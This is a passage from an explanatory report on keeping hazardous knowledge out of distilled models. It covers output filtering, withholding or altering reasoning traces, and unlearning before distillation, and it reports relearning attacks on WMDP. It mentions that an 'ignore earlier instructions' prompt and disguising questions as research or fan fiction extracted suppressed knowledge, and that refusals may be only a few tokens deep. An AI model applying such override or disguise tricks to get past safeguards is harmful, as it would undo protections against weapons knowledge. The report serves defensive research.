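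*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports how many pieces of creative writing two filters removed, though the filters targeted references to demographic groups rather than hazards. The researchers used keywords to remove pieces that named a group, then had a judge remove any that referred to it indirectly. In one set of 6,653 pieces, the keywords removed 168 and the judge another 896. In a second set of the same size, the keywords removed 381 and the judge another 261. These counts don't measure how many of the removed pieces were harmless, or how many references both filters missed.

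Most filters examine one sample at a time, so they can miss a procedure whose steps are spread over twenty harmless-looking answers. They can also miss things that no reader could find in the text. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing the harmful actions from synthetic records of AI agents at work did not reduce misalignment in the models trained on those records. A teacher's attitude can apparently survive this kind of filtering, as it does in subliminal learning.

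Filtering can even make a student more likely to help with dangerous requests. The teacher's refusals often mention the hazardous subject, so a filter for such subjects will probably remove many of them. The student is then trained on few examples of refusing, and it may still have hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

### Errors in a set of 800,000 samples

Suppose a developer has 800,000 samples, about as many as DeepSeek used, and 4,000 of them contain hazardous details. These 4,000 cover 400 separate facts, and each fact appears in ten samples. The table shows three settings of one filter (all the numbers are invented):

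| Setting | Hazardous samples caught | Harmless samples removed | Hazardous samples missed | Facts left in at least one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 796 (0.1%) | 800 | 357 |
| Medium | 95% | 7,960 (1%) | 200 | 160 |
| Strict | 99% | 39,800 (5%) | 40 | 38 |

At the medium setting, the filter misses only 5% of the hazardous samples but leaves 40% of the facts in the data. To remove a fact, it has to catch all ten samples that contain it, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. A real filter would tend to miss the same kinds of wording, so its misses would probably cover fewer facts. A student also may not learn a fact from a single sample, so the filter could reduce what it learns by more than the last column suggests.

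The medium setting removes 11,760 samples, about two-thirds of them harmless. The wrongly removed samples make up only 1% of the harmless data, but they will come mostly from subjects that resemble the hazardous ones. If the data included 10,000 science samples and half of the wrongly removed samples came from that group, the student would lose about 40% of its science samples.

The developer wouldn't know how many hazardous samples the filter had missed. Someone who read 1,000 random samples that passed the medium setting would have a 78% chance of finding nothing hazardous.

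Developers' reports don't always include the real figures that could replace these invented ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* evaluates the finished model and concludes that it adds an immaterial amount to the biological weapons capability already available from open models. Such a test can help developers decide whether to release a model, but it can't measure how many hazardous samples a filter caught.

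The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as effective against some undesired capabilities. It also lists difficulties, including cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality and the many languages of internet text. Whether a passage is harmful can also depend on its context.

### What harmless answers still teach

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much a student gains when its training data contains no answers about the hazardous subject. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of answers from the same teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set was about chemical weapons, and the other contained only harmless answers about a closely related subject. They then graded both students' answers to the chemical weapons tasks against reference answers.

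The student trained on hazardous answers recovered 50.9% of the gap between the original student and the teacher, while the student trained on harmless answers recovered 33.7%. The researchers conclude that filters provide some protection, since restricting the student to harmless answers reduced its gain by a third.

A filter might prevent more than a third of the gain in practice. To avoid training on the test, the researchers removed every hazardous answer that mentioned a substance that appeared in the test tasks. A student trained on everything the teacher could write, including those answers, would probably have recovered more than 50.9%.

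However, the set of harmless answers may still have contained some hazardous information. A model judge rated the danger of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed those that scored above 2. If the judge missed anything useful for the tasks, that information would have contributed to the 33.7%.

The gain depended heavily on how close the harmless subject was to the tasks. Training on a somewhat less similar subject recovered 28.6%, and training on more distant ones recovered between 7% and 17%. The highest of these, 16.9% for biology, is misleading because one of the eight "chemical" tasks was mainly about a biological weapon. Some tasks also required general laboratory skills, which a student model could learn from many sciences.

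In their main experiment, the researchers used a different set of harmless answers and four students. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, recovered the least, at 24.7%. Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most, at 38.8%, with Gemma 2 27B and the largest student, Qwen 2.5 72B, in between. Larger students may recover more, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size because the students came from three model families.

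A newer teacher made a bigger difference. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the harmless answers, following nearly the same recipe, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap to the older teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of 38.8%. Harmless answers from the newer teacher taught the student more than hazardous answers from the older one. The researchers didn't train a student on hazardous answers from Claude 4 Opus, so a filter might still prevent a third or more of the possible gain.

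The student also kept improving on three tasks as the data grew to 10,000 samples, but on others it stopped improving after about 500. An outsider who sends more queries can therefore make up for some of what a filter removes.

### Style, new facts or better use of old ones

Writing more like its teacher might have raised the student's grades, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain from the closest subject. The answers on distant subjects were in a similar style, and the least helpful of those subjects recovered only 7.4% of the gap, about a fifth as much as the closest one, even with any benefit from style included.

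In two baselines, students trained on either their own answers or chemistry textbooks gained little or got worse. Getting used to the format therefore wasn't enough to explain the gains from the teacher, and the teacher was more useful than ordinary teaching material. But the textbooks were for school pupils and undergraduates and may have lacked practical detail, so specialist literature might have worked as well as the teacher.

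To look for new facts, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked how often Llama 3.3 70B gave a correct sequence of reactions before and after training on harmless answers. They did this for four of the weapons tasks, with 40 answers to each:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 16% | 17% |

On task 5, the student started to give a correct sequence that it had never given before. The researchers interpret this as the student learning a hazardous fact from harmless data. But it gave the correct sequence in only about four of 40 answers (11%). If training had made no difference, all four correct answers would come from the same side of training, either before or after, about one time in nine. The loss on task 4 is much harder to attribute to chance, so the evidence that training removed a fact is stronger than the evidence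 that it added one.

The student may also have known the sequence for task 5 already. A model that gives it 2% of the time has a 45% chance of never giving it in 40 answers. Training could then have raised a small probability instead of teaching anything new. Another complication is that the researchers took the sequences they counted as correct from strong models' answers, not from published chemistry.

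Another experiment provides better evidence that the student had learned to use its knowledge. The researchers gave both the original and the trained student the correct sequence in the prompt. The trained student generally made equal or better use of it, and on two tasks the sequence helped it much more than it helped the original. Both models had the same information, so the difference must come largely from skill. The trained student had also gained less on tasks about making a substance, which depend more on knowing the right sequence, than on most other tasks.

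None of these controls shows whether the teacher needed any hazardous knowledge, because the researchers had no second teacher that was as good at chemistry but lacked that knowledge.

### The cost of a wider filter

A filter could prevent more of the gain if it also removed the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous one. Kaunismaa and colleagues see some hope in how quickly the gain shrinks as the subjects become less related to the hazardous one, because a developer wouldn't have to remove all of science. But the closest subjects include a lot of ordinary chemistry used in medicine, manufacturing and teaching.

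A demonstration system guarded by classifiers refused many legitimate questions without reducing what a student could gain from its answers. It refused 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA and 99.92% of the harmless questions from the main experiment. A student trained on the harmless answers it did provide still recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on harmless answers from an unguarded teacher.

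Developers who distill their own models have an easier choice because they write the prompts. If they want a student for mathematics and programming, they can leave out chemistry and biology. But a student meant for chemists or doctors needs those subjects, and removing them could also make it worse at recognising dangerous mistakes.

General benchmarks may not reveal how much legitimate knowledge a student loses through filtering. If a filter removes half of a student's knowledge of one branch of chemistry, and that branch accounts for 1% of a test, the student's score will fall by about half a percentage point. To measure the loss properly, a developer needs a separate test on the legitimate subjects closest to the filter's target.

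### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

Many companies have stopped giving customers the probabilities behind a model's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the risk that outsiders will extract information about the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also provide summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full traces.

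Withholding the teacher's probabilities should prevent most of the leakage that Behrens and Zdeborová found, in which soft labels for some random pairs revealed others. But it doesn't protect a fact that the teacher writes down, and it wouldn't have prevented the gains on chemical weapons tasks that Kaunismaa and colleagues reported, because they trained their student models on text alone.

Withholding reasoning can have a large effect in mathematics. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, after changing the answers in one of several ways:

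| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's mathematics | Student's programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| Rewritten as freely as possible | 69.4% | 90.2% |
| 30% replaced with wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% |

Only removing the reasoning did much harm, and only in mathematics, where the student ended up worse than before distillation. Jiang suggests that training on bare answers taught it to skip the working. Anyone who got this result could go back to the original student, so the defence prevents an improvement but doesn't make the available model worse.

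Removing the reasoning may also have damaged the answers. The teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though the teacher had worked out each answer before the reasoning was removed. Removing only the reasoning should have left those answers intact. If answers were often lost, the student trained on many broken examples, and the experiment overstates both the effect of hiding reasoning alone and how much doing so would harm customers.

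The programming result is more relevant to hazardous procedures than the mathematics result. A mathematics answer can be a single number, which contains almost none of the reasoning behind it, but a computer program contains the steps of the solution, so the student can learn them even without an explanation. Jiang thinks this is why programming survived every change. A laboratory procedure is similar, because its steps are the answer. Hiding the reasoning would withhold the teacher's doubts and rejected options, but a student could still learn the steps.

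### Altering the traces

A company may want customers to see a model's reasoning but not want competitors to train on it. Researchers have therefore tried to produce reasoning traces that people can still use but that a student model learns little from, an approach known as antidistillation.

One early method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's probabilities while it writes. The company keeps a small model as a stand-in for an unknown student. For each possible next token, it estimates how much worse the stand-in would perform after a small training step on that token. With the teacher's temperature set to 1, the new probabilities are

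q̃ᵢ ∝ qᵢ × exp(λΔᵢ)

where qᵢ is the teacher's original probability for token i, Δᵢ is the estimated harm to the stand-in, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 70% and 30%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Their new probabilities are 46% and 54%, so the teacher now slightly prefers the token that is worse for the student.

The disadvantage is that the teacher gets worse too. In the original tests on school mathematics, students lost about 40% of their accuracy when the teacher lost 20%. Libon and colleagues found that even this protection depended on the collector being unsophisticated. When they allowed for simple text cleaning and more queries, the students' loss shrank to a few per cent at milder settings.

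*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which traces that resist distillation better often sound less natural. It also reports that DOGe, an earlier method that retrains the teacher's final layer, preserved the teacher's reasoning but lowered students' performance by only 4.38%. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should test the fluency and usefulness of the traces as well as the teacher's accuracy, because a customer may need more than a correct final answer.

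Other methods let the teacher finish and then rewrite its reasoning trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on school mathematics after training on clean traces, 13.6% after training on rewritten ones, and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. Rewritten traces were slightly better for the student than no traces in five of six comparisons, so rewriting was nearly as effective as withholding the reasoning entirely, and customers still had a trace to read.

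Ordinary rewriting had no effect in Jiang's experiment, but *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of traces in ways that make them harder to learn from, so the kind of rewriting evidently matters. Paraphrasing those traces with a model didn't make them as useful to the student as before, which suggests that word choice isn't the only thing that makes them harder to learn from.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* describes a method that removes the teacher's self-talk, such as its hesitations, from its reasoning traces and tries to keep all the information. Students with up to 32 billion parameters learned less from the rewritten traces. The method is promising for a company that wants to protect its model's reasoning, but it is a poor safeguard for hazardous facts because, if it works as intended, every fact in the original trace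 is still there for the student to learn.

### Deleting the most influential sentences

*Protecting the Trace* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) presents TARS, a method that deletes the sentences that seem to matter most to the teacher's reasoning. It builds on the finding by Bogdan and colleagues that a few sentences, often plans or changes of approach, have an unusually large effect on the rest of a reasoning trace.

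TARS finds these sentences using the teacher's attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text as it predicts the next token. The researchers run the teacher on sample traces and pick the heads that focus most sharply on a few distant sentences. For a new trace, they score each sentence by how much attention it receives from these heads later in the text, ignoring the sentences just after it, and delete the highest-scoring ones. This doesn't change the teacher's final answer, which has already been generated.

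On mathematics problems, TARS deleted up to ten sentences per trace, which removed 22% of the text and left the teacher's accuracy at 56.0%. Antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher's accuracy to 36.3% and filled 41% of the text with repetition. A student with 1 billion parameters scored 11.9% after training on the TARS traces and 7.9% after training on the antidistillation traces, so TARS was the weaker defence against someone who used the traces without altering them.

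The difference nearly disappeared when the collector could choose among four traces per problem. The student trained on TARS traces stayed at 11.9%, while the other student rose to 11.0%. Deleting random sentences hurt students much less than deleting influential ones, so shorter traces alone don't explain the effect.

Deleting sentences also makes a trace harder for readers to follow, because its plans and corrections are missing. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model judge rated the original traces 4.42 out of 5. The rating fell to 3.67 with ten sentences deleted and 1.96 with thirty. These ratings are only a rough guide to what a customer would think.

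TARS did not make students worse at MMLU-Pro at any strength the researchers tried. This may be because these questions depend more on facts, many of which remain after the influential sentences are deleted. The students may also have learned little from the original traces, so the deletions had little to prevent.

Hartman and colleagues, Libon and colleagues, and Jiang did not test hazardous knowledge. The MMLU-Pro result is a reason to doubt that TARS would keep hazardous facts from a student, though it might make the student worse at using them to plan. Developers who distill their own teacher have little reason to use altered traces, because the alterations would also weaken the student's legitimate reasoning.

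A company could also replace true hazardous facts in a teacher's answers with false ones, instead of disrupting the reasoning around them. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar without a teacher, by adding synthetic documents with false information about biological threats to a model's training data. The model seemed slightly slower to learn the real information later, but they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They suspect that the documents needed more careful design and that their simple tests could have confused the result. If a company altered a teacher's answers this way, some customers might also act on the false information in a laboratory.

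## Removing the knowledge from the teacher before distilling

A developer could remove hazardous knowledge from the teacher before distilling, instead of filtering the teacher's outputs. An output filter can only catch knowledge that appears in an answer, and it can't catch hints in the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that truly lacked the knowledge couldn't pass it on through its answers or its probabilities.

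The developer could train a new teacher on filtered data, but would have to pay for pretraining twice. Unlearning is much cheaper. The developer collects text on the unwanted subject (the forget set) and text on things the model should still know (the retain set), then briefly trains the existing model on both. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the forget set. Gradient difference lowers the probability of the correct next token. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads text on the subject.

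Hazardous knowledge often survives attempts to remove it from the teacher. Distillation may help remove what remains, but most of the evidence comes from harmless stand-ins (Korean text and multiplication), with a few tests on WMDP.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model that fails every question on a subject may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but not use it. Researchers check with a relearning test, in which they briefly retrain the model on the removed subject and measure how fast the ability returns. If the weights still hold the knowledge, a little text is enough to restore the ability.

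In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B scored 26% on WMDP biology after a standard unlearning method, about what guessing would give. After retraining on 60 samples from the forget set, it scored 63%, close to the 64% that other researchers have measured for the original model. Sixty samples could hardly have taught it that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes similar work in which researchers attacked models unlearned on WMDP. They concluded that existing methods were not much harder to undo than ordinary safety training, and that both mostly hid the knowledge.

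### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning still fails when a model imitates ignorance almost perfectly. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had learned. In one experiment, they used models with 100 million parameters and wanted to keep English but remove Korean. In the other, they used models with 300 million parameters and wanted to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. For each experiment, they trained one model on everything and another, which they called the oracle, on everything except the unwanted subject.

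They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities, using forward KL on text that included the unwanted subject. One student started as the model that had learned everything, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the oracle. No real unlearning method could be expected to do better, since a developer doesn't normally have an oracle to copy.

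To test relearning, the researchers retrained both students and the oracle on the unwanted subject for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the Korean experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They tried ten learning rates (settings for how far each step moves the weights) and used the results from whichever worked best, as a determined attacker would. The student that had started with the knowledge recovered it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

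The oracle is needed for comparison because any model learns something from this much retraining. One of the researchers says in a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that even the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached 50%.

Lee gives an explanation in a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities at once. Training the model to behave differently on one subject needs only a small change, which leaves most of the learned structure in place, so retraining only has to reconnect it. A student that starts with random weights never had that structure and has to build it.

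### Distilling an unlearned teacher into random weights

Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with a teacher that a developer could make. They applied an unlearning method (gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU) to the models that had learned everything, then distilled the results into students with random weights.

The unlearning appeared to work well. MaxEnt raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 and barely changed its loss on English. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so the teacher's predictions on Korean had become little better than random.

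The students trained on the original text, including the Korean and the multiplication, but their targets were soft labels (the teacher's probabilities for the next token) rather than the actual next token. A student that copies nearly uniform probabilities for Korean text learns to make similarly uncertain predictions, however much Korean the text contains.

In the relearning tests, the unlearned teachers got their old abilities back quickly. Their students took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. All three unlearning methods improved in both experiments, though by different amounts.

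Unlearning before distilling mainly reduces the amount of labelling needed. To filter a pretraining collection, a developer has to decide whether to keep each document, while the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the data. The method did not reduce compute, because the students trained for as many steps as a model trained from scratch. A company that already planned to distill its model would only need to add the unlearning step.

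### A cheaper version

For everyone else, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing. The student's starting weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights, N for random noise, and β for the size of the noise. The mixing parameter α sets how much of the unlearned model the student keeps. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and when α and β are both 1 it starts from random weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher until the student has regained 95% of its performance on the subjects it is meant to keep.

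A higher α made the student slower to relearn the unwanted subject, but it also took more training to repair. An α of 0.2 already helped noticeably for Korean, while multiplication and division showed little benefit below 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

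A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that getting even halfway to the robustness of filtering took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The researchers replied that the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, since a large company may have faster ways to distill. They also agreed that adding noise only to the relevant weights might take less compute than adding it to all of them.

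Some later work supports targeting specific weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that how far unlearning moves the weights is a poor predictor of how well a model will resist relearning, because random damage can move them just as far. A better predictor is whether unlearning changes the weights that matter for the unwanted subject and spares the others.

### The test on WMDP

Korean and multiplication are easy to separate from English and addition. To test UNDO on something closer to hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a released Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and evaluated the model on WMDP biology and cybersecurity. They unlearned each subject with MaxEnt or RMU and ran seven kinds of relearning attack.

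UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and with both unlearning methods. But the resulting models scored an average of 4.88 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods offered about the same trade-off between general knowledge and resistance to relearning, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the Korean and arithmetic experiments.

Lee and colleagues think they trained the students too little. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the Korean experiment, repairing a student with an α of 0.6 took about 35% of the original training text. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. They also lacked Google's original text, which may cover more subjects than their substitute.

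Their results at different values of α fit this explanation:

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so at 0.6 the student was only guessing. The researchers therefore used 0.25 without noise for the WMDP tests, multiplying every weight by 0.75. This is a long way from random weights, and well below the level that made a difference in the arithmetic experiment. The WMDP result is encouraging for such a mild treatment, but it is little evidence of how a student with random weights would do. A developer with enough compute to train one might get a much safer model, or might find that weapons-related biology is harder to separate from the rest of biology than Korean is from English.

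### What a weakly cleaned teacher passes on

How well the method works is limited by how well the teacher was unlearned. On arithmetic, the teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction after MaxEnt, and its accuracy on multiplication and division fell to 1.3%. After RMU the figures were 62% and 6.8%, so RMU was worse both at preserving the skills the researchers wanted to keep and at removing the ones they didn't. The RMU teacher's student still relearned multiplication and division more slowly than its teacher, but faster than the students of the other two teachers.

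Lee and colleagues suspect that the teacher's probabilities still contained enough information for the student to rebuild the ability. A teacher can answer a question incorrectly while its probabilities still reveal much about the correct answer. For example, when asked for 7 × 8, it might give 54 a probability of 10%, give 56 a probability of 9%, and spread the rest thinly over hundreds of other numbers. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it will always be wrong, but a student trained on its soft labels learns that 54 and 56 are each far more likely than any other number. One weak result can't prove that this happened, since RMU also works differently from the other methods.

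The researchers mention a similar failure in the LessWrong post, without giving figures. They made a small teacher unlearn how to tell very short, simple stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. Retraining easily brought the ability back, which they say would not have happened if they had trained a new model on data with those stories filtered out.

Filtering the distillation text didn't reliably work either. In a preliminary experiment with such stories, the researchers removed the unwanted material from the text but left the teacher unchanged, and the student still learned the unwanted ability. The same procedure worked for Korean. They think the results differed because of how similar the unwanted text was to the remaining text. Stories with trees start much like other stories, so the teacher's predictions on the remaining stories include trees, whereas the teacher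 is unlikely to predict Korean after English text. To show how a fact could leak, they describe a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. The developer deletes every sentence that names the secret place, but when a harmless sentence names the other, the teacher gives both places a high probability.

Hazardous biology is probably more like the stories, because it shares most of its vocabulary and methods with ordinary biology. Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments also suggest this, because soft labels for some random pairs revealed other pairs.

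Whether unlearning closes this leak depends on how it changes the teacher's predictions on harmless text. A commenter on the post argued that RMU roughly makes a model produce noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If so, an unlearned teacher would leak as much through harmless text as the original, and distilling it would be no safer than distilling the original on filtered text. One of the researchers guessed that small changes in the probabilities on harmless text matter, but they had not run the experiment. This is probably the most useful thing for a developer with a hazardous teacher to find out, because it determines whether unlearning adds anything to a good filter.

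Thorough unlearning is also harder on WMDP's subjects than on multiplication. Lee and colleagues found that the usual training documents worked badly with methods other than RMU, especially in biology. They thought the hazardous and harmless documents differed in too many irrelevant ways, so they had a language model turn both into questions and answers. *SHRED* (2026), a later unlearning method that uses distillation, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cyber score by only 3 to 5 points, and pushing the score lower ruined the model's general knowledge.

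### Teachers that only refuse

A teacher that refuses dangerous questions but still knows the answers is an extreme case of weak cleaning. If a developer trains the student on the teacher's sampled responses to such questions, the student will mostly get refusals. If the developer instead uses the teacher's soft labels on existing text, there may be no question to refuse. The teacher is predicting each next word of the text, and its knowledge will affect those predictions.

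A commenter on the LessWrong post made this point about text from pretraining, adding that refusal is "often just a few tokens deep". On-policy distillation could have the same weakness. If a student starts to answer a dangerous question, the teacher may at first favour a return to refusing, but a few words later it may favour the correct continuation. Lee and colleagues did not test refusing teachers, so how much knowledge a student would inherit from one is unknown. Their results with RMU on arithmetic suggest that it could be more than the teacher's answers reveal.

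### Students that are already pretrained

The main result doesn't apply to the usual pretrained student, which may already have the hazardous knowledge. Distilling from a clean teacher doesn't remove that knowledge. Even if the developer distills on hazardous text and the student learns to match the teacher's lack of knowledge, it is in the same position as the student that copied the oracle almost perfectly and still relearned fast.

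A student made by pruning the teacher, like Ministral 3, has the same problem, because it would start with any hidden knowledge that the pruning didn't remove.

The result is more relevant to models that learn from a teacher during pretraining, as Gemma 3 did. Even then, it applies only if the student learns about the unwanted subject solely from the teacher's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues' students did. If the developer mixes soft labels with ordinary next-token training and leaves the hazardous documents in the training data, the student can learn from those documents directly.

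The closest thing to a larger test so far seems to be one in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, and it used a pretrained student. The teacher was one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned the hazardous biology. The student was Zephyr-7B, which had. After on-policy distillation on WMDP's biology material, the researchers trained the student on school mathematics and checked whether the biology came back. They compared it with a copy of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, using the stricter version of WMDP biology that doesn't show the answer options:

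| Model | Before mathematics training | After | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr, unlearned with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr, distilled from the filtered teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

The distilled model was much more stable, although it started with a higher biology score and did worse on the general tests. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding about pretrained students, because the test was far easier. Training on school mathematics, which contains no biology, can accidentally undo weak suppression, as it seems to have done with RMU, but an attacker would retrain the model on biology. Until someone tries that, the result shows only that distillation hid the knowledge more securely than RMU did.

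### DUET and other methods that keep the original weights

Some newer methods use distillation for the unlearning itself. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) create the teacher by instructing a model to refuse questions on a subject. The student is the same model without the instruction, trained to match the teacher's logits for the 1,000 most likely tokens at the start of the answer. The method needs only questions, not written refusals, because the student learns from the teacher's logits.

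With 200 questions per subject, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 29.4% on WMDP biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% on WMDP cybersecurity. The model's MMLU score rose slightly, but MMLU is so broad that it can miss a loss in a narrow area, and for cybersecurity the teacher's instruction was to refuse every question about computer security, including harmless ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested how easily a user could reverse the effect, using questions about the Harry Potter books as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They scored answers by how closely the wording matched the correct ones. The original model scored 40.0, the same model with the instruction 4.5, and the DUET student 6.0. When the researchers added a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, the instructed model's score rose to 37.6, while the student's rose only to 7.3. Training had made the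 refusals much harder to override with a new instruction. But when the researchers disguised the questions as academic research or fan fiction, 35.6% of attempts still got the information from the student, so it had not forgotten the books.

DUET does not include a relearning test. Its student would probably fail one, because it keeps the original weights and learns only how to begin its answers. If a developer then used this model to teach a new student with random weights, the model's soft labels for the middle of a passage might be almost as informative as they were before unlearning.

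However, distilling into the original weights may sometimes work. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method for removing visual knowledge from models that handle both images and text. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten data raised accuracy on it only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

Ordinary unlearning has also improved since Lee and colleagues' experiments. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), relearning raised a model's score only from 22.8% to 26.4% on WMDP biology and from 25.9% to 31.6% on cybersecurity. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, training on 60 samples brought Zephyr-7B back to 63% on biology, but only to 36% when the paper's method was used.

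These results challenge Lee's suspicion in the later post that no low-compute method will ever remove knowledge robustly from a finished model. Lee thinks heavy damage to the weights is necessary for robust removal but not sufficient. But a few dozen samples are a much weaker attack than 500 steps at the best of ten learning rates, so a method that survives the weaker attack may still fail against the stronger one.
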